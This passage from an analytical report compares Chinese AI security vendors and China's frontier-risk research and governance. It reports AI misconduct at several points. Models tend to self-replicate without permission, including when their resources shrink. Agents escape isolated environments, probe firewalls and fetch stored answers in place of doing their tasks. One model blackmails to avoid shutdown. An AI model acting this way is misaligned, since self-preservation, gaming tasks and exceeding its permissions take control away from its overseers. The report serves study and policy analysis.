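Topsec publishes a more useful breakdown of its revenue. *天融信(002212)：Q3收入降幅收窄 AI安全商业化落地加速*, a brokerage report (盖 and 邹, 2026), lists Topsec's revenue from protecting AI separately from its revenue from security products that use AI. The table compares the two companies with Qihoo 360, whose revenue figure is from its third-quarter report.

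| Company | Products that protect AI | Clients or partners | AI figures, January–September 2026 | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi An Xin | AI gateway, agent platform, SafeSkill, model assessment | Trials with manufacturers and carmakers; a technology group | Orders above 50 million yuan, including above 35 million for AISOC | 2,266 million yuan |
| Topsec | Model gateway, data monitoring, interface audits | Government, finance, telecoms, energy, transport | Revenue of about 23 million yuan from protecting AI and 164 million from AI-enabled security | 850 million yuan |
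| Qihoo 360 | Agent management and protection | Alliance of domestic hardware and software makers | No separate figure in the quarterly report | 6,325 million yuan |

Topsec is much smaller than Qi An Xin, but its revenue from protecting AI exceeded Qi An Xin's orders for everything except AISOC. Topsec's 164 million yuan from AI-enabled security is harder to compare, because vendors can count established products in that category once they add AI features. Qi An Xin's total may be low partly because the company counts more strictly. Both companies sell much more AI-enabled security than protection for AI systems.

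Topsec also makes broad claims for its products. In August 2026 an investor asked whether they could prevent an attack like a recent one, which the investor attributed to an OpenAI agent acting on its own. According to 财闻, Topsec replied that its gateway, data monitoring and interface audits could guard against agents' autonomous actions, but the company cited no test.

NSFOCUS, another established vendor, sells a protection system for large models and an assessment system that competes directly with Qi An Xin's model assessments. NSFOCUS says the assessment system simulates 21 kinds of attack, including hidden instructions and poisoned training data, and draws on more than 100,000 test cases.

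Young AI companies are also entering the market. *Orbital Supervision 模型安全评测平台 用户使用协议（企业版）* (2026), a user agreement from the Shanghai company 布兰矩阵, covers attack tests on models, tests of their guardrails, a protection service that clients can connect to their own software, and a scanner for agents' skills. The scanner does much the same job as SafeSkill. Qi An Xin's advantage over a firm like this is probably less its technology than the engineers, contracts and monitoring equipment it already has at its clients.

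### Qihoo 360's answer to Mythos

Qihoo 360 is the rival with the most similar range. It offers agent protection to clients preparing for attack drills. 古 (2026) reports that 360 searches for flaws and "shadow agents", which employees run without approval, before a drill, monitors around the clock during it and recommends repairs afterwards. Qi An Xin also supplies teams for attack drills, so the two firms can compete for the same budget.

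360 has far more money to spend. It made a net profit of 324 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and held 18.2 billion yuan in cash, more than ten times what Qi An Xin had at midyear. But its revenue includes sales from a large internet business, so total revenue is a poor measure of its position in AI security.

The two differ most clearly in how they responded to Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic limited access to the model, and in April 2026 it let more than 40 organisations use a preview to strengthen their defences under Project Glasswing. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon". *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports his argument that American organisations could now search Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even see the tool, and that a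 Chinese equivalent would act as a deterrent.

On 24 June 2026 Zhou presented 360's version, a vulnerability-finding agent called 图龙锋. He said China should not simply copy the American reliance on computing power and stronger models. 360 instead combines language models, its experts' methods and a library of known flaws in a group of cooperating agents. A companion system, 仪天阵, sorts alerts and responds to attacks, so it competes with AISOC.

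According to 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026), which carries 360's publicity, the agent had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them. The vulnerabilities were in open-source code, operating systems, office software and agent platforms.

The confirmed cases, about 3% of the total, are the stronger evidence that the agent works. The rest are not necessarily false, since some may be awaiting review or 360 may not have submitted them. But readers can't judge the larger number without knowing how many of the flaws were new, serious and exploitable. Zhou also said that the agent matched Mythos, but the announcement includes no direct comparison. A fair comparison would give both systems the same software, time and computing budget, then count the flaws that outsiders could reproduce.

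360 is offering the agent first to selected Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, through an alliance called 磐石之盾. The first members include the chipmakers Phytium, Hygon and Biren, the operating-system developers Kylin and UnionTech, the database company Dameng and China Mobile's cloud business. This is a sensible place to start, because repairing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects every client that installs the update. The alliance also gives 360 close ties to companies whose products public bodies are buying to replace foreign ones.

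The alliance is not exclusive. Hygon signed an agreement with Qi An Xin the following month to run QAX-GPT on its chips and develop joint security appliances. The larger drawback is for organisations outside the alliance. *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Gartner, warns of "double exclusion" for technology chiefs in China who can use neither Mythos nor 360's agent. It recommends continuous checks for exposed systems, faster repairs and plans to isolate local networks.

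Qi Xiangdong gave different advice two days before Zhou's launch, as Qi An Xin began its own week of AI product releases. 紫牛新闻's *告别“哪里漏补哪”* (2026) reports that he told clients to stop chasing vulnerabilities and build layered defences that hold while vulnerabilities remain. He argued that AI had industrialised attacks and that even the best models had flaws, citing two new Anthropic models that he said hackers had broken within 72 hours of release.

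There is a good case for Qi's approach. A client cannot repair a flaw until the software's maker issues a fix, and a power company may have to wait months to safely restart a control system. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them, finding more will not help much. Separating networks and limiting each account's access can contain an attacker who uses an unreported flaw.

However, layers of defence are also software and can have flaws. In Qi An Xin's own test attack, the testers used an unknown flaw to get through the bastion host meant to protect the internal network. 360 wants to automate the work of finding such flaws before attackers do.

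The two firms' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Zhou accepts that nobody can find every vulnerability, which is why 360 sells 仪天阵 as well. Qi An Xin also runs the Butian vulnerability-reporting platform and scans for vulnerabilities under its service contracts. Each chairman stressed the part of the work for which he had a new product to sell, and a client with enough money would want both.

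## Frontier risks: Qi An Xin compared with China's AI safety institutes

Qi An Xin and 360 both sell defences against attackers who use AI, and large-scale cyberattacks are a frontier risk. Most of China's public research on the other frontier risks, such as help with weapons and loss of control, comes from government-backed laboratories and universities.

### Who works on frontier risk

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. Those institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. As of June 2025, it represented China in discussions abroad and advised the government but did no testing of its own (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some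 of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

They trace the network to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The group gained standing at home in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris.

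The network is centred on Tsinghua University, which provides its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. A network also spared officials from choosing one institution as the national authority.

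Testing therefore falls to the members. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most relevant work, although its main purpose is to support China's AI industry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from October 2024, describes the laboratory's SALAD-Bench, which tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons and for manipulation of users. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier risk. It sets "red lines" that models must not cross and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings.

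Concordia AI mostly brings people together and reports on the field. In 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risk. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does technical research. One of its papers from August 2025 proposes making fine-tuning less risky by adjusting particular "safety neurons" in a model.

### Testing whether agents copy themselves

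The Shanghai AI Laboratory paper *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives an example of a test for loss of control. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the researchers placed AI agents in two situations where the agents might copy themselves without being asked. In one, the load on a computer system rises sharply, and the agent could make copies to monitor it better. In the other, the agent's operating resources shrink.

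The researchers divided self-replication into four stages. The agent has to recognise that its situation calls for action, form an intention to replicate, create a working copy and check that the copy has achieved its purpose. Separating the stages helps distinguish an agent that never tried to copy itself from one that tried and failed.

More than half of the 21 models (at least 11) showed a tendency towards what the researchers call "uncontrolled self-replication", but the two situations are not equally worrying. Adding copies of a program to handle a heavy load is ordinary engineering, and the concern is that the agent does it without permission or limit. Copying itself because someone has cut its resources looks more like self-preservation. None of the four stages covers what happens when an operator tries to delete the copies, so the result shows a tendency to replicate, not an ability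 to resist control. Newer models have also replaced those of mid-2025, so the share may be quite different now.

Other Chinese researchers test for biological misuse. A team from Peking University and partner universities in China and the United States built SafeProtein, which tests AI models that design proteins. Its benchmark uses 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins. Attempts to bypass the models' safety filters and regenerate harmful proteins succeeded up to 70% of the time. This work requires biologists and specialised models, and Qi An Xin has no similar product.

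### Frontier risk in official documents

The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's standards committee TC260, warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. It describes a longer-term risk that AI will acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

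The countermeasures are uneven. Against weapons misuse, TC260 recommends keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets, limiting what services can do and tracing how customers use them. But it classifies loss of control as an "ethical risk", together with discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its technical measures for that category are filtering data and checking outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Only the emergency controls could help against an AI system that resists its operators. Elsewhere the framework proposes registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, but it does not specify the threshold.

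Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and added preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, 姚 and colleagues (2026) of Fudan University describe the new version as a thorough revision of the principles, risk categories, technical measures and governance mechanisms. By September 2026 the Chinese press was referring to version 3.0.

The framework is voluntary, and the more detailed rules include little of it. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI services mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the first draft of the national standard based on that document left those risks out. The 31 risks in the final standard do not include them either.

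Later documents follow the same pattern. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies that sorts incidents into content, data and cyberattack categories and ranks them in four levels of severity. According to AI Safety in China, the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. In it, the state promises better risk monitoring and safety oversight but places no new duties on developers.

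TC260 is preparing a mandatory standard for agents that would go further by requiring them to have an emergency shutdown. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the working group behind it, has spoken publicly about loss of control. For now, a Chinese organisation can satisfy the detailed rules without testing for loss of control. That matters for Qi An Xin because its clients buy much of their security to comply with regulations.

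### What Qi An Xin has published

Qi An Xin's sustainability report for 2025 has a section on technology ethics. A data security committee, a product committee and the office of the company's chief AI engineer share responsibility for this area. The company commits to human decision-making and oversight, and says its internal rules forbid unauthorised AI deployments.

Qi An Xin checks its models from development through use. Before training, staff review where the data came from and whether its use is lawful. During training, they remove sensitive information, look for bias and run standard test sets, which the company does not name. At release, they tell users how the system handles their data, and they protect the system against attack and abuse. Afterwards, they collect complaints, audit code and update a list of ethical risks. Outside organisations also assess the models' ethical compliance.

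These checks cover privacy, fairness, transparency and misuse in general, and they are sensible for a model that helps analysts sort security alerts. The ethics section does not mention loss of control, biological or chemical misuse, deception by models or tests for dangerous capabilities. The main risk the company identifies there is commercial, because differing ethical rules abroad could keep it out of foreign markets or lead to investigations.

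The company's other research has a similar focus. It says it published ten industry reports in 2025, and the four it shows cover vulnerabilities, emergency response, the software supply chain and the skills of ethical hackers. Its XLab research team published another 22, on subjects including botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Qi An Xin also helped draft 22 national cybersecurity standards published that year. The company has researchers and experience drafting standards, but these documents do not show it applying either to the risks of advanced models themselves.

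An older source, the editorial in 奇安信's *2024北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), a special issue of its magazine on its annual conference, gives some idea of how the company framed the issue. It lists the new risks of AI as insecure data labelling, data flows and training, along with fake content, and concludes that clients should work with large security companies. Chen Zhimin, a guest speaker and former deputy head of the internet regulator, went further, saying that AI must always remain under humans' safe control. Another guest, Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on AI strategy, told the conference that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Because both were guests, their views are not evidence of the company's own position.

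The strongest evidence that Qi An Xin considers frontier risk is in a different part of the sustainability report, a table of emerging risks. There the company describes AI systems that could carry out a whole cyberattack without human help, from choosing a target and finding a flaw to gaining higher privileges and stealing data. It expects such systems to threaten both its clients and its own data centres, and presents AISOC as its response.

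So the view is right about most frontier risks, as far as these documents go, but wrong about cyberattack.

### Two kinds of work

| | Safety institutes and university laboratories | Qi An Xin |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Loss of control, deception, weapons misuse, cyberattack | Intrusion, data leaks, forbidden content, misuse of agents |
| What they examine | Models and agents in constructed situations | Clients' networks, applications and installed models |
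| Method | Benchmarks, attempts to bypass safeguards, simulated pressure | Monitoring, filtering, access control, attack drills |
| Output | Papers, test sets, risk frameworks, policy advice | Products, engineers' services, incident response |
| Funding | Largely public | Mainly clients, with some state research projects |
| Users of the work | Developers, officials, other researchers | Public bodies and large enterprises |

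Qi An Xin and the institutes differ in funding only by degree. By the end of 2025, Qi An Xin had taken on 144 national research and demonstration projects in fields that included AI security. The institutes also have commercial ties. Developers take part in CAICT's evaluations partly because a good score helps them sell.

The difference in what they examine matters more. A laboratory can remove all of a model's safeguards to see what it is capable of, without harming anyone outside the experiment if it behaves badly. Qi An Xin usually works with a model that someone else has trained and a client has already chosen. It can restrict what the model does for that client, but it has little reason to find out what the model would do under other conditions.

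### Where they meet

Cyberattack is the clearest overlap. The laboratories study how much a model could help an attacker, while Qi An Xin has to detect and stop the attack. Qi An Xin's task has become more urgent since Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month of restricted testing. 姚 and colleagues point out that the model found flaws faster than people could repair them. They want governments to treat AI attacks on power grids and financial systems as an intolerable risk, on a par with loss of control over highly autonomous systems. Qi An Xin already protects organisations in the power and financial sectors.

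Qi An Xin reports that nearly 60 major operators of critical infrastructure use AISOC, and that the platform assesses alerts with more than 93% accuracy. The company puts the share of useless alerts its AI removes at up to 90% in the chairman's letter and at 99% in the section on research. None of these figures measures defence against an autonomous attacker, so it is unclear how well AISOC would cope with one. A direct test would run an attacking agent on a copy of a client's network, with and without AISOC, and compare how far the agent got.

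Qi An Xin's work also overlaps with that of the safety institutes in agent security. The Shanghai laboratory's agent, which tries to copy itself when its resources shrink, needs permission to start a new server or write to another machine. An agent platform that denies those permissions would stop it at the third stage, regardless of why it tried, and a log would record the attempt. Judging by its documents, Qi An Xin did not design its platform with this danger in mind, but the control would still work.

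It would work only while the agent stayed within the platform's reach, and an agent good at finding vulnerabilities might escape. The platform also would not show that the same model was likely to attempt replication elsewhere. Only tests like the laboratory's can show this before a client installs the model.

CAICT is an institutional link between the two groups. It belongs to CnAISDA and also certifies products, so it could turn a laboratory's test for self-replication into a requirement for agent platforms, which would give sellers a reason to pay attention to the test. There is no sign in these sources that it has done so yet.

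### 360 talks about loss of control

Unlike Qi An Xin, the security vendor 360 has spoken publicly about frontier risks. On 17 September 2026, its AI security laboratory published a report on testing large models, covered in 封面新闻's *大模型安全测评不能只凭“聪不聪明”* (2026). The laboratory warned of a serious risk of losing control of models that work as "digital employees". It cited recent safety tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind broke out of isolated environments and reached real systems.

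Most of its examples, however, are more familiar: leaks of sensitive information, unauthorised tool calls and business processes carried out wrongly. 360 recommends checking whether training data is lawful, whether an agent can be tricked into exceeding its permissions, and whether the operator can block and trace abnormal events. It also wants stricter tests for higher-risk uses and new tests after every change to a model or its tools. Qi An Xin could endorse almost all of this without mentioning "loss of control".

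Zhou Hongyi went much further a month later in an interview with the news site 钛媒体. In *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he said loss of control was certain and unavoidable, and only the scale of the harm was in doubt. He distinguished three causes, the first two being criminal misuse of AI and random errors by models. The third worried him most. He argued that training rewards a model for reaching its goal, so a strongly motivated agent may override the moral rules it has learned, even if it is not conscious.

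This is close to what safety researchers mean by the term. Zhou said that in 360's own tests, when an agent discovered that the answers to its task were stored elsewhere on the disk, it would fetch them rather than do the work. He also said that OpenClaw agents inside a company network had probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases. In his view, the agents did these things as a way to finish their tasks.

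Both examples are relevant but anecdotal. Zhou did not say which models cheated, how often, or whether a clear instruction would have stopped them. The Shanghai researchers specified the situations they studied, divided the behaviour into stages and counted the models involved. The tests that Zhou's company, 360, has described publicly cover permissions, data and harmful output. They would catch some consequences of the behaviour he fears, but they do not appear to measure a model's tendency to behave that way.

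Zhou also has a commercial interest in the problem, since 360 sells AI "guards" that watch a client's agents and can shut them down. He argued that only AI can fight AI that has gone out of control. In the same interview, he accused American developers of exaggerating their models' dangers for publicity, and a reader might be equally skeptical of his own warnings. Those warnings still have some value, because clients can learn from them that an agent can cause harm without an attacker.

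### Sensible specialisation or a gap?

Qi An Xin has good reasons to leave most of this work to others. It has no evident expertise in dangerous pathogens, and its language model is built for security work rather than general use. It is losing money, so a research programme without a paying client would be hard to justify. It also sells controls for agents, which gives it an interest in making agents look dangerous, so a public laboratory's assessment of their risks would be more credible.

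This division of labour relies on others to cover the rest, but Singer and colleagues found that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members was sometimes unclear. The main figures that 姚 and colleagues give on deception by AI come from tests of American models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when threatened with shutdown. Chinese laboratories do test for related behaviour, but no detailed rule requires developers to run such tests or to act on a bad result.

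Specialisation still seems right for biological weapons, where Qi An Xin would add little. The case for it is weaker for cyberattack and agents, because the company has experience the laboratories need. In May 2024 alone, its attack team ran 31 exercises against targets including banks, power companies and transport operators. People with that experience could judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter on a real network, which a benchmark score cannot settle.

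Information could also get lost between the two groups. Suppose an agent at a power company copies itself to a second server without permission. A Qi An Xin engineer might be the first to notice, and would delete the copy and tighten the agent's access. TC260's emergency guide has no category for this kind of incident, so the company might report it as a cyberattack or not report it at all. The developer and the laboratory that tests for this behaviour might never hear of it.
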